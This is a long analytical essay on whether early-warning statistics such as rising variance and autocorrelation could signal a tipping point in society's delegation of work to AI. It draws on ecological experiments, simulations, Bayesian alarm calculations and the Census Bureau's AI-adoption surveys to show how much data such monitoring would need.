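| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they rose in healthy ones too. Mean temperature distinguished the two groups slightly better, although it doesn't measure recovery. With only ten hives, guessing would give a score between about 0.3 and 0.7 two thirds of the time. The study therefore gives no evidence that the indicators work, but it is too small to prove that they don't.

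The team also tested an alarm based on mean temperature, because that measure had the best score. They chose the threshold that best separated the two groups in the same data, which should have made the alarm look more accurate than it was. With frequent readings, the alarm went off in all ten hives. With daily averages, it went off in all five treated hives but only three of the infested ones. Some alarms came weeks before the hive's temperature dropped, but because the alarm also went off in every healthy hive, only its timing could help a beekeeper.

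Several conditions for a usable warning were missing. Bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer, so the temperature can stay steady while the colony shrinks. The random fluctuations weren't independent of one another, and an infestation can get worse quickly. In simulations, the indicators needed about 1,600 days (over four years) of data to show a significant trend, but mites and the virus they carry can destroy a colony within one or two years.

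### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 20 out of 100 professions are approaching a tipping point in delegation, and that the method has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for delegation. The method gives 12 correct alarms among the 20 professions approaching a tipping point and 24 false alarms among the other 80. Since 12 of the 36 alarms are correct, an alarm raises the probability that a profession is approaching a tipping point from 20% to 33%. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to 12.5%.

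In general, if p is the probability before the alarm, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

probability after an alarm = ph/[ph + (1 − p)f].

With a hit rate of 60%, the results are:

| Probability before the alarm | After an alarm, if f = 30% | If f = 10% | If f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 24% | 39% |
| 20% | 33% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 67% | 86% | 92% |

The probability that an alarm is right depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Starting from 20% with the original rates, raising the hit rate from 60% to 90% would make the probability after an alarm 43%, while halving the false-alarm rate would make it 50%. The result for students is hard to use for the same reason. If 80% of the students who don't drop out also show signals, then even with a hit rate of 88%, a signal raises the probability of dropping out only from 20% to 22%.

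A weak alarm can still be useful if the response is cheap. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that a beekeeper might welcome an imperfect warning a month ahead. If a government can completely prevent a loss of influence, and acts whenever this costs less than the expected damage, it would be willing to pay up to 20% of the damage without the method. With the method, it would be willing to pay up to 33% after an alarm and up to 12.5% otherwise. The method changes the decision only for measures that cost between 12.5% and 33% of the damage. For example, with or without an alarm, the government should keep some trained staff in reserve if this costs 5% of the damage, and shouldn't ban AI if this costs half of it.

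The starting probability is the hardest number to estimate, because it includes the chance that delegation has a tipping point at all. Proverbio and colleagues recommend checking first whether a system can tip. Models of the bee colony they studied supported a tipping point, but the warnings still didn't work. Models of delegation differ on whether there is a tipping point. A rise in both variance and autocorrelation doesn't count as two independent warnings, because both depend on the same recovery rate and often come from the same data.

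### What the successes have in common

The most convincing successes are experiments. Boettiger and colleagues describe one in which yeast cells grew well only when there were enough of them, so a population that became too sparse collapsed. The population recovered more slowly as the experimenters brought it closer to collapse. Another team found the same slowing in cyanobacteria, which too much light can kill. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues added predatory fish to a lake to change its food web, and kept a neighbouring lake as a control. The warning signs appeared in the altered lake.

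In all three cases, the experimenters had good reason to expect a tipping point before they looked for a warning. They also knew what was driving the system towards it, because they controlled the change. They took enough measurements to follow the recovery, and had replicates or controls to compare the indicators against. Boettiger and Hastings point out that replicated experiments avoid the selection problem, because researchers keep every case, not only those that collapse.

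Delegation clearly has only one of these features, frequent measurement. AI companies can record hourly how much people use their systems, although this measures delegation, not human influence. It is uncertain whether a tipping point exists, and no experimenter sets how fast AI improves. No country is isolated enough from AI to serve as a control.

Smaller controls are possible, though. A tax authority could keep AI use constant in some randomly chosen offices and increase it slowly in others. If the indicators rose just as often in the first group, they would be giving false alarms. A rise only in the second group would be better evidence for the method, although smooth S-curve growth in AI use could also cause it.

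## Which measure of human influence would slow down?

A test on tax offices or any search for slowing in national statistics would need a variable to measure. The choice matters because most of a society's variables needn't slow down before a tipping point.

If the ball's valley gradually flattens in the east-west direction but stays steep in the north-south direction, the ball takes longer and longer to return after a push to the east, but returns as quickly as ever after a push to the north. A record of its north-south position would show nothing unusual until the valley disappeared. Similarly, as a system with many variables approaches a fold, its recovery rate falls to zero along only one direction, which mathematicians call the dominant eigenvector. A measure that mostly reflects movement in other directions can miss the slowing.

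### A measure made of two variables

Suppose two variables receive independent shocks of strength 1. The slowing variable's recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.2 as a fold approaches, while the steady variable's recovery rate stays at 1. By the formula s²/(2k), the slowing variable's variance grows from 0.5 to 2.5, and the steady variable's variance stays at 0.5.

Now suppose that the only available measure is a weighted average of the two. If the slowing variable has weight w, the variance of the measure is

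w² × (variance of the slowing variable) + (1 − w)² × (variance of the steady variable).

With a weight of 0.2, the variance rises by 24%, from 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.34 at the start to 0.04 × 2.5 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.42 at the end. With a weight of 0.8, it rises nearly fivefold, from 0.34 to 1.62.

| Weight on the slowing variable | Variance at the end, relative to the start | Lag-1 autocorrelation at the end (0.37 at the start) | Distance to the fold already covered when variance is up by 50% |
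|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 | Variance never rises |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 0.48 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.74 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.81 | 57% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 56% |

The last column assumes that the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line, as it does for dx/dt = a − x².

A rise of 24% is hard to distinguish from chance. With n independent observations, an estimate of the variance has a typical relative error of √(2/(n − 1)), which is 14% for 100 observations. A comparison between two such estimates is therefore uncertain by about 20%. Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren (2024), in *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes*, point out that this relative error is the same for every variable, so a measure with large fluctuations isn't automatically better.

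*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that, in the general case, a measure's variance eventually grows without limit unless the measure is exactly perpendicular to the slowing direction. But steady fluctuations in other directions can hide this growth until the system is very close to the fold.

They also show that an analyst who mistakes the measure for the slowing variable will underestimate the danger. In the example with a weight of 0.2, a 24% rise in variance would suggest that the recovery rate had fallen from 1 to 0.81 and that the system had covered about 34% of the distance to the fold, when it had actually covered 96%. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a clear warning is not evidence that a system is far from tipping.

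They also found that in a model with inertia, the variance of the system's position (its level) grows near the fold, while the variance of its speed (its rate of change) stays constant. Growth rates can hide slowing even without inertia. In the two-variable example, the variance of the slowing variable rises fivefold, but the variance of its change from one observation to the next rises by only 43%. An analyst with yearly growth figures for AI use should therefore convert them back into levels.

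### The part that collapses may give no warning

Monitoring the thing we are afraid of losing may not warn us of its collapse. The model of young fish, adult fish and predators that Boettiger and colleagues describe comes from Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. The predators collapse at the fold, but their numbers gave no warning in any version of the simulation. The slowing direction lies almost entirely along the number of young fish, which fishery managers often don't count.

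The warning signal also depends on the direction of the shocks. When they hit all three groups in the same way, autocorrelation fell in every group, including the young fish, as the collapse approached. A recession that hits every profession at once could similarly hide one profession's loss of stability.

The usual headline measure of the Atlantic current is also a poor one for early warning. *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points* (Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that large fluctuations increasingly point towards the unstable equilibrium as a fold approaches. The best measure should therefore have a value at the unstable equilibrium that is very different from its present value.

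In the simplest ocean model, the strength of the current depends on a temperature difference minus a salinity difference. The variance of the current's strength only doubled before the collapse, while the variance of the sum of the two differences rose much more. In a model with five regions of ocean, the variance of the salinity rose tenfold in two regions and hardly changed in two others. The variance of a combination of variables chosen to point toward the unstable equilibrium rose almost twentyfold.

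Nobody can calculate the unstable equilibrium for human influence. But if Sienicki and Sienicki are right about what makes disempowerment permanent, the biggest difference there would be in whether people still have replacement options and the right to revise the arrangement. Statistics on AI use would measure these only indirectly.

### Monitoring a few parts of a large system

A government couldn't apply even a good measure to every profession and office. Measuring only some of them can still work if those are the ones that will tip. In *Evaluating the performance of multivariate indicators of resilience loss*, Weinans, Quax and colleagues (2021) simulated ten plant species and ten pollinator species, and five of the pollinators died out. They computed 13 indicators from groups containing half of the species. The indicators worked well when the group included the pollinators that died out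 and badly when it didn't. The best groups did better than all 20 species together, because species that weren't involved weakened the signal. For some groups, the indicators even pointed to increasing resilience.

Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, studied a different kind of transition. They simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators, which behave like metronomes that pull one another into step. When the pull is strong enough, the whole network begins to move together. The table shows how often an automatic test detected this transition in advance from only three to five oscillators:

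| Oscillators monitored | Using how closely they moved together | Using the fluctuations of each one |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% |
| Best ones, chosen close to the transition | 90% | 100% |
| Best ones, chosen halfway to the transition | 56% | 88% |
| Those with the most connections | 76% | 91% |
| Random ones | 38% | 82% |
| Those with the fewest connections | 9% | 35% |

A third indicator, the variance of how closely the oscillators moved together, worked every time with the full network but at most 5% of the time with these small groups. So an indicator that works on complete data can fail on a sample. To find the best oscillators, Kato and Masuda had to observe the whole network first, and they chose much better when they observed it near the transition. They also couldn't measure false alarms, because every simulation ended in a transition.

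In other simulations, *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals* found that monitoring about 20% of a network usually works almost as well as monitoring all of it, and that monitoring more never makes the warnings worse. This seems to conflict with the pollinator result, perhaps because only a quarter of the species in the pollinator study died out. *Early warnings for multi-stage transitions in dynamics on networks*, also based on simulations, recommends monitoring parts that haven't tipped yet but are connected to parts that have. If translators had already tipped, the next people to monitor would be the editors and interpreters who work with them.

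Real records are less encouraging. *Prolonged Instability Prior to a Regime Shift* examines diatoms, a kind of algae, in the sediment of Foy Lake, where the mix of species changed abruptly about 1,300 years ago. Most species showed no warning signs before the change. One would have been good to monitor, but nobody could have known beforehand which one.

### Why a growing share fluctuates more

Many possible measures are shares, such as the percentage of workers who use AI or the percentage of decisions that people make themselves. If a statistics office estimates a share p from a random sample of n people, the sampling variance is

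p(1 − p)/n.

When use grows from 10% to 30%, p(1 − p) grows from 0.09 to 0.21. With a fixed sample size, the sampling variance therefore rises 2.3-fold, even if use is as stable as before. In a survey of 1,000 people, the typical error grows from 0.95 to 1.45 percentage points.

Autocorrelation can help expose this artefact, because the errors of separate samples are unrelated. Suppose true use fluctuates with a variance of 1 squared percentage point and an autocorrelation of 0.6 throughout. In surveys of 1,000 people, the measured variance rises from 1.9 to 3.1 while the measured autocorrelation falls from 0.32 to 0.19, whereas real slowing would raise both. Analysts can also subtract the sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, from the measured variance if the office publishes its sample sizes.

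Above 50%, the artefact reverses. As use grows from 50% to 90%, the sampling variance falls by 64%, which could hide a real loss of stability. Measuring the share of work people still do themselves doesn't avoid this, because p(1 − p) is the same for both shares.

### Five candidate measures

The table lists five candidates, from the most to the least likely to show slowing in time to be useful:

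| Measure | Level it fluctuates around | What disturbs it | How fast it responds | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people override AI advice | The rate at which people disagree strongly enough to act | Publicised mistakes, new models, heavy workloads | Days to weeks | Influence over single decisions |
| Performance without AI | The skill at which practice makes up for forgetting | Staff turnover, training, new tools | Months to years | Ability to take work back |
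| Share of tasks delegated | The share at which nobody gains by switching | Scandals, price changes, new models | Days for individuals, years for offices with long contracts | Use |
| Labour's share of income | About 60% in the United States | Recessions, strikes, oil prices | Months to years | How much the economy depends on people |
| Response of policy to voters | The usual effect of public opinion on laws and spending | Elections, wars, financial crises | Years | Influence over the state |

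This ranking rests on reasoning, since nobody seems to have tested any of the five for slowing as people delegate to AI.

Overrides are the first measure to consider because they are frequent and each one is a person changing an outcome. But the raw override rate is ambiguous. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 10% of cases and doctors catch 80% of them, so they override it in 8% of cases. If the rate falls to 3.2%, the AI may be making mistakes in only 4% of cases, or the doctors may be catching only 32% of the mistakes. A hospital could find out which by planting known errors in practice cases and recording how many the doctors catch.

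The catch rate would stop measuring doctors' influence if they learned to recognise the planted cases, or if their corrections no longer changed the treatment. A quick recovery could also be misleading. If doctors check carefully for two weeks after a scandal and then go back to signing without reading, their habits are stable, but they have already given up most of their influence.

Performance without AI shows whether people could take the work back, but it responds slowly. If skill recovers from disturbances at 0.02 per week, the rate at which the endoscopists lost theirs, monthly scores already have an autocorrelation of 0.92. Halving the recovery rate would raise the autocorrelation only to 0.96. The variance would double, but establishing that would take many years of tests. Testing people more often would give them practice and so change the skill being measured. The measure would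 also fail completely if people kept their skills but lost the authority to use them.

The share of tasks delegated is the easiest measure to record, and in several of the models of skill loss it slows down before the tipping point. But it measures how much AI is used, so it would stay at 100% while the city in the bus example lost its influence. It would also fail as a warning if it kept climbing or if offices changed what they count as delegated.

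Kulveit and colleagues suggest related measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates. These would be worth tracking, but they too measure what AI does, not whether people could change it.

Labour's share of income has the longest record of the five, and it is close to the centre of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But it averages over so many professions that a slowdown in one could be hard to see. Suppose 20 independent professions contribute equally to its fluctuations, and the recovery rate of one falls from 1 to 0.2. That profession's variance rises fivefold, but the variance of the total rises by only 20%. Recessions, which affect all professions together, would make even this rise harder to see.

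Labour's share can also move separately from influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could live well on dividends or state payments while having less say in what the economy produces. Looking at wages instead wouldn't solve this, because in a simplified projection they include, wages grow early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

How much policy responds to voters is the measure closest to what human influence means. A researcher could estimate how much public spending changes when opinion shifts by ten percentage points, but each estimate requires data on many issues over several years. If the researcher uses ten-year windows and moves them forward a year at a time, neighbouring estimates share nine of their ten years. Their autocorrelation would be about 0.9 even if the underlying yearly figures were unrelated, so it could rise only slightly to warn of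 a tipping point.

Policy could also match public opinion because the government shaped that opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states much more power over culture. If a government uses AI to persuade voters to want what it already plans to do, policy will match opinion almost perfectly even though voters have little influence. Demands with a known outside cause, such as calls for better flood defences after a flood, would be safer to study, but such events are too rare to provide a regular series.

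### Recording several measures together

Since nobody knows the slowing direction in advance, it may be better to record several measures and estimate the direction from the data. *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts* (Ghadami, Chen and Epureanu, 2020) did this for simulated ecosystems. In a chain of four competing species, the slowing direction had weights of about 0.73 and 0.66 for the two middle species, 0.16 for one end species and almost zero for the other. Only the middle two gave reliable warnings. The method infers these weights from how the species' natural fluctuations are related over time, so it doesn't require a model of the ecosystem. For delegation, it would require records of AI use, catch rates and unaided skill from the same offices at the same times.

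Combining several measures can also make better use of limited data. *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks*, a study of West Nile virus, found that indicators combining several variables were more reliable than single-variable ones when observations were sparse. Masuda and colleagues show that averaging the variances of several variables usually reduces the error, but helps little if the variables are strongly correlated. In that case, the correlation itself may be informative. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (2025) suggests that covariance, which measures how much two variables move together, may give a better warning than variance if parts of a system become more synchronised.

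The best way to combine measures of AI use and skill depends on how the two change together in the deviation that recovers most slowly. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, the deviation that stops recovering at the fold has one percentage point more AI use for every percentage point of skill lost. An official index that added the two percentages would stay the same during such a deviation, so it would show no slowing. An index that subtracted skill from AI use would still show it.

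## How long a record does the method need?

Even a well-chosen measure needs a record long enough to show its recovery slowing down. Each step of the analysis, from detrending to testing whether the indicators rise, can produce a false alarm or hide a real warning, and both errors are more common with short records.

### Subtracting the trend

AI use is growing, and the method's result can depend on which curve an analyst subtracts to remove that growth. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the US Census Bureau's fortnightly estimates of the share of American employers that use AI in any part of their business. Over 24 rounds, from November 2025 to early October 2026, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. The lag-1 autocorrelation of what remains is 0.34 if the analyst subtracts the best-fitting straight line, but −0.17 if they subtract a parabola. Growth sped up during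 the year, so the figures lie mostly above the straight line at both ends and below it in the middle, and these runs on one side of the line look like slow recovery.

A poor fit can also make the indicators rise over time. Suppose AI use follows a smooth S-curve, growing by about 65% a year at first, and each fortnightly figure has an independent random error of about 0.3 percentage points. An analyst subtracts a straight-line trend from each two-year window. When use is around 2%, the curve is almost straight and the autocorrelation is close to zero. Five years later, when use is 21%, the curve bends most sharply. The variance has more than doubled and the autocorrelation has risen to about 0.5, but only because a straight line no longer fits.

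A curve that follows the data too closely causes the opposite error. If deviations take three months to fade, subtracting a three-month moving average removes much of each deviation along with the trend, and may hide any slowing.

Sparse data make this worse. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, simulated 400 records of a harvested population moving towards a fold. They thinned each record from 20,000 observations to 2,000, 200 and 100, and then detrended it. The indicator still rose more often than it fell with 2,000 observations, but with 200 or fewer it fell about as often as it rose. The population covered only a quarter of the distance to the fold, so the signal was probably weak even in the full records.

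Real-time monitoring also has to remove the trend using only past data. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* does this with a trailing average, which lags behind a rising series. If AI use rises by 4 percentage points a year, a six-month trailing average is about 1 point too low, and at 8 points a year it is about 2 points too low. The study's variance formula squares each distance from this average, so the lag would add about 1 to the variance at the slower pace and 4 at the faster one, and faster growth alone would look like a loss of stability.

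### Overlapping windows

*No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that the right window length depends on how fast the system responds. A longer window gives a more precise estimate, but fewer of them fit into the record.

Sliding the window one step at a time makes the record seem to hold more independent data than it does. In the study of car adverts, Boulton and colleagues calculated each trend from 1,286 daily values of an indicator, but their five and a half years of data hold only two full two-year windows that don't overlap. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so if the indicator rises by chance, it keeps rising or stays high for a long time, and Kendall's tau, the usual measure of the trend, is high.

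This effect grows with window length. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues kept outside conditions constant, so any trend was accidental. A tau that ranked in the top 10% with windows of 5% of the record ranked only in the top 40% with windows of half the record. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows a stable simulated population whose autocorrelation rose by chance with a tau of 0.7, not far below the 0.758 that Boulton and colleagues found for adverts.

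Very short windows don't solve the problem. Li (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated 18-observation records containing sudden shifts and computed the variance in windows of four observations. The variance appeared to rise before about 73% of the shifts, whether they were small or ten times as large. Li suspects that the indicator was picking up noise.

### Shocks that persist

The formula for lag-1 autocorrelation assumes that each shock is unrelated to the last. Suppose instead that successive shocks have an autocorrelation of g, while a deviation shrinks by the factor f in each time step. The measured autocorrelation is then

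(f + g)/(1 + fg).

With f = 0.37 and independent shocks, this gives 0.37, as it should. It gives 0.53 if g is 0.2 and 0.79 if g is 0.6. Raising g from 0.2 to 0.6 also raises the variance by 35%, even if the individual shocks are no larger and the system recovers just as fast. This could happen if newspapers used to drop an AI scandal after a few days but now report on it for weeks. Both indicators would rise together, so checking that they agree wouldn't expose the false alarm. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) also warns that changing, correlated noise can raise both indicators in a linear system, which has no tipping point.

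In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that when shocks are persistent, variance and autocorrelation still tend to rise towards a fold, but by different amounts than the usual formulas predict. An analyst who uses those formulas to convert autocorrelation into a recovery rate will get the wrong rate.

Filling gaps in the data can also add false persistence. The calculation requires evenly spaced observations, so analysts often interpolate, drawing a smooth line between the points on either side of a gap. Boettiger and Hastings point out that this creates autocorrelation that was not in the system.

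### Testing for a rise

Kendall's tau compares every pair of values in a series. It is the number of pairs in which the later value is higher minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For the series 2, 3, 5, 4, five pairs rise and one falls, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau measures how consistently an indicator rises, not how far, so an autocorrelation that rises at every step from 0.40 to 0.41 has a tau of 1.

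The standard significance test for tau assumes that the values are independent, but values from overlapping windows aren't. Boettiger and Hastings warn that with enough data this test will find a significant trend whether or not there is a warning signal.

It is better to compare the observed tau with values from simulated series that have memory but no change in recovery. Chen and colleagues attribute one such method to Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. The analyst fits a simple model with constant properties to the detrended data, uses it to generate many artificial series, called surrogates, and applies the same windows to each.

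Chen and colleagues fitted such a model to a single record and used it to generate 200 surrogates. They then simulated the original system 200 times to find the true spread of tau, and the surrogates' spread was close to it. They also recommend a faster alternative, the modified Mann–Kendall test, which widens the expected spread of tau to allow for the overlap between windows. The spread it gave was similarly close to the true one, and it required no simulations.

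If only 0.1% of the surrogates have a higher tau than the real series, a system with constant properties would rarely produce such a trend. That doesn't make a tipping point 99.9% likely, as Chen and colleagues explain. The trend could also appear because the shocks have become more persistent, or because delegation is halfway up a smooth S-curve.

### How many observations?

Even a fair test needs enough data. If the true lag-1 autocorrelation is f, an estimate from n observations has a typical error of about

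√((1 − f²)/n).

Suppose the autocorrelation rises from 0.4 in an early window to 0.6 in a later one. If each window has n observations, the difference between the two estimates has a typical error of √((0.84 + 0.64)/n) = √(1.48/n). For the difference of 0.2 to be twice this error, n must be 148. Two separate windows therefore need 296 observations, or about 11 years of fortnightly data, 25 years of monthly data or 296 years of annual data.

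This standard is lenient. When the true difference is exactly twice the typical error, about half of all estimates fall below that level, so the analyst would miss the rise about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 300 observations in each window, or 23 years of fortnightly data in total.

### More frequent data hardly help

A statistics office could not solve this by collecting figures every day, because neighbouring daily figures are so alike that each adds little information about how the system recovers.

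To see why, write Δ for the time between observations and T = nΔ for the length of the window. When Δ is small, the autocorrelation is about 1 − kΔ, where k is the recovery rate, and so 1 − f² is about 2kΔ. An error in the autocorrelation becomes an error in k when we divide it by Δ. The typical error in the recovery rate is therefore

√(2kΔ/n)/Δ = √(2k/T).

The number of observations has dropped out, and only the length of the window matters.

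Suppose the recovery rate falls from k to k/2 between one window and the next. The typical error of the difference is √(2k/T + k/T) = √(3k/T). The true difference, k/2, is twice this error when kT = 48, so each window must last 48 recovery times at the original rate. Using the variance instead of the recovery rate requires about 50 recovery times.

If a system recovers in three months, each window has to last at least 12 years. The table shows how the frequency of the data changes this:

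| Frequency | Observations in each window | Years in each window |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 130 | 32 |
| Monthly | 193 | 16 |
| Fortnightly | 357 | 14 |
| Weekly | 668 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,400 | 12 |

Using monthly instead of quarterly figures halves the wait. Daily figures would require thirty times as many surveys a year as monthly ones, but would shorten each window only from 16 years to 12.

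The honey bee study found the same limit in simulated colonies. Proverbio and colleagues sampled the colonies at intervals from a tenth of a day to 200 days, and no interval gave a lasting significant trend in one-year records.

If a system recovers in a week, a window of 48 recovery times lasts less than a year. Daily records of how often staff override AI advice might therefore be usable, if the override rate returns to normal that quickly after a disturbance. If an office takes a year to recover, each window would have to last 48 years.

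The method also assumes that conditions change very little within a window. At the pace METR measured, a doubling every 3.6 months, AI's time horizon would double 40 times in 12 years. No plausible equilibrium for delegation would stay roughly in place for that long. Shorter windows would reduce this problem but contain too few recoveries.

### The records of AI use

The best public record is probably the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It samples about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups of 200,000. A different group reports every two weeks, so each business answers every 12 weeks for a year (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026).

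The survey has asked about AI since September 2023. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question, and in October 2026 it changed the wording again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that a presidential order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This leaves three short series:

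| What the survey asks about | First used | Rounds so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 | About 53 |
| AI in any business function | November 2025 | 24 |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | October 2026 | 2 |

The last row counts the rounds in Kent Applied's table, which runs to 1 November 2026. If the Bureau never changes the question again, the third series will reach 296 rounds in early 2038. By the same calculation as before, the smallest change in autocorrelation detectable by splitting a series into two windows is about 0.7 for the 24 rounds of the second series and about 0.5 for the 53 rounds of the first.

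The record has other interruptions. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* says that the Bureau draws a new sample every year and that the government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025. The sample last changed in July 2026, so even the 24 rounds with identical wording don't all come from the same sample.

The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) includes a quarterly survey of individuals, the Real-Time Population Survey. In that survey, the share of workers who use generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, a period that covers six quarterly observations.

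Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, publishes a monthly AI Index based on those businesses' spending. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share of businesses that used AI in December 2025 at 46.6%, compared with the Bureau's estimate of 18%. Ramp's data don't depend on how people understand a survey question, but they probably miss businesses that use Google's Gemini at no extra charge. Even if the index went back to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it would have only 49 monthly values by November 2026.

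The AI company Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. The index classifies samples of conversations with the company's Claude models by task and by how much of the work people hand over. This is closer to measuring delegation than asking people whether they use AI. But the reports are occasional, and even monthly ones would have given only 23 observations by December 2026. Anthropic also keeps replacing the models, and later reports added data on business customers, so a change in the results may reflect a different product or a different group of users.

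### When the question changes

A change of method can look exactly like critical slowing down. Measured use had reached about 10% under the first Census question, and the first round under the second question gave 17.3%. Suppose an analyst joins the two series and computes the indicators in a two-year window with this jump in the middle. The fortnightly figures normally vary around a smooth trend with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, a variance of roughly 0.13. The jump adds about 12 to the variance and pushes the autocorrelation above 0.9, because nearly every figure is on the same side of the average as the one before.

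Detrending with a moving average doesn't remove the jump cleanly. The average starts to rise before the jump and keeps rising after it, so the detrended record has a run of low values followed by a run of high ones.

An analyst would probably notice a jump of that size and subtract it, but the indicators could still rise. Suppose that under the old question, true use fluctuates with a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.6, and sampling error adds another 1 to the variance, so the measured autocorrelation is 0.30. The broader question raises the level from 10% to 18% and makes the true fluctuations 1.8 times as large. Their variance rises to 3.24, while the sampling variance, which is proportional to p(1 − p), rises to 1.64. Total variance therefore rises from 2 to 4.9, and the measured autocorrelation from 0.30 to 0.40, even though businesses recover from disturbances as fast as before.

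Better measurement can also raise the measured autocorrelation. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* describes this happening when newer satellite sensors with less random error replace older ones. In the same example under the old question, cutting the sampling variance from 1 to 0.25 would raise the measured autocorrelation from 0.30 to 0.48. But the total variance would fall, so requiring both autocorrelation and variance to rise would prevent this false alarm.

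Small breaks in the record are hard to recognise. When "Super Intelligence" replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the survey question, the figure fell from 24.6% to 24.2% for all businesses and from 27.6% to 24.6% for those in health care and social assistance. The new wording may have confused some of these businesses, but the health care figure had also fallen by 3 points between two rounds in early 2026, when the question stayed the same.

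Statistical tests for sudden shifts don't help much with short records. In Li's simulations, a common method needed at least 30 observations and a shift of about twice the standard deviation of the noise to find a single shift reliably. With 18 observations and two very large shifts, it found the right number of shifts in 75% of cases when the noise was independent, but in only 35% when the noise had an autocorrelation of 0.6. Another algorithm, PELT, still succeeded in 85% to 91% of cases with autocorrelated noise.

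A statistics office can do more to protect a record by asking the old and new questions side by side for a year or two. Analysts could then compare the fluctuations as well as the levels. The Census Bureau had good reason for its first change, since some businesses that used AI for hiring or accounting answered no because they didn't count this as producing goods or services. But Ramp reports that an economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it meant starting again. Because the method needs decades of consistent data, even an improved question can delay its use.

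### What better statistics can add

Surrogate tests reduce false alarms, but they don't strengthen a weak signal. Fitting a model to the whole record can help more, because it uses the exact sequence of observations and doesn't require sliding windows.

Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to each of three records. In one model the recovery rate was constant, and in the other the system was moving steadily towards a fold. They then simulated 500 new series from each fitted model and counted how often the two methods could tell which model a series came from. With both methods set to give false alarms for 5% of the stable series, they detected these shares of the series approaching a fold:

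| Record | Observations | Detected by rising variance | Detected by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the last two records, rising variance did no better than chance. Comparing models worked much better, but with 40 observations it still missed 39% of the series approaching a fold. To detect 90% of them, it would have raised false alarms for 55% of the stable series, slightly more than the 49% for rising variance. Boettiger and Hastings call their comparison a best case, because the simulated systems matched the models' assumptions. The ice core result also depends on how fast the fitted model approaches the fold, so 121 observations wouldn't necessarily be enough for AI use.

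*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) uses a simpler test. Variance should grow faster and faster near a fold, so the test checks whether an accelerating curve fits the variance clearly better than a straight line. In simulations, it detected between 93% and 100% of approaching tipping points, depending on the system, and gave no false alarms in 200 runs that had no tipping point. In half of those 200 runs, stronger noise alone had produced an average tau of 0.87, which would easily have counted as a warning under the usual test.

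But Masuda used 100 observations to estimate each variance, and the method can't raise an alarm before it has estimates for ten values of the control parameter. With fortnightly data and separate windows, that would take 38 years. Overlapping windows would shorten the wait, but Masuda hasn't tested how well the method works with them. The other model-based methods that Masuda reviews mostly used between 250 and 2,000 observations for each value, although one often worked with 100 or 150.

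Masuda's method was also less reliable at locating the tipping point. Under good conditions, 70% of the estimates for the main test system were off by no more than a tenth of the distance from the starting point to the fold. With autocorrelated noise and unevenly spaced conditions, only 32% were that close. Masuda didn't apply the method to real data, because there is still little experimental evidence that variance grows near tipping points the way the theory predicts.

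Machine-learning detectors are trained on many example series, usually simulated, to detect the patterns that come before a tipping point. They may pick up patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Masuda notes that hardly anyone has compared them directly with other modern methods, so it is unclear how much they would improve on model comparison. A detector's error rates also apply only to systems like those it was trained on, and nobody has a record of a society losing influence to AI to train one on.

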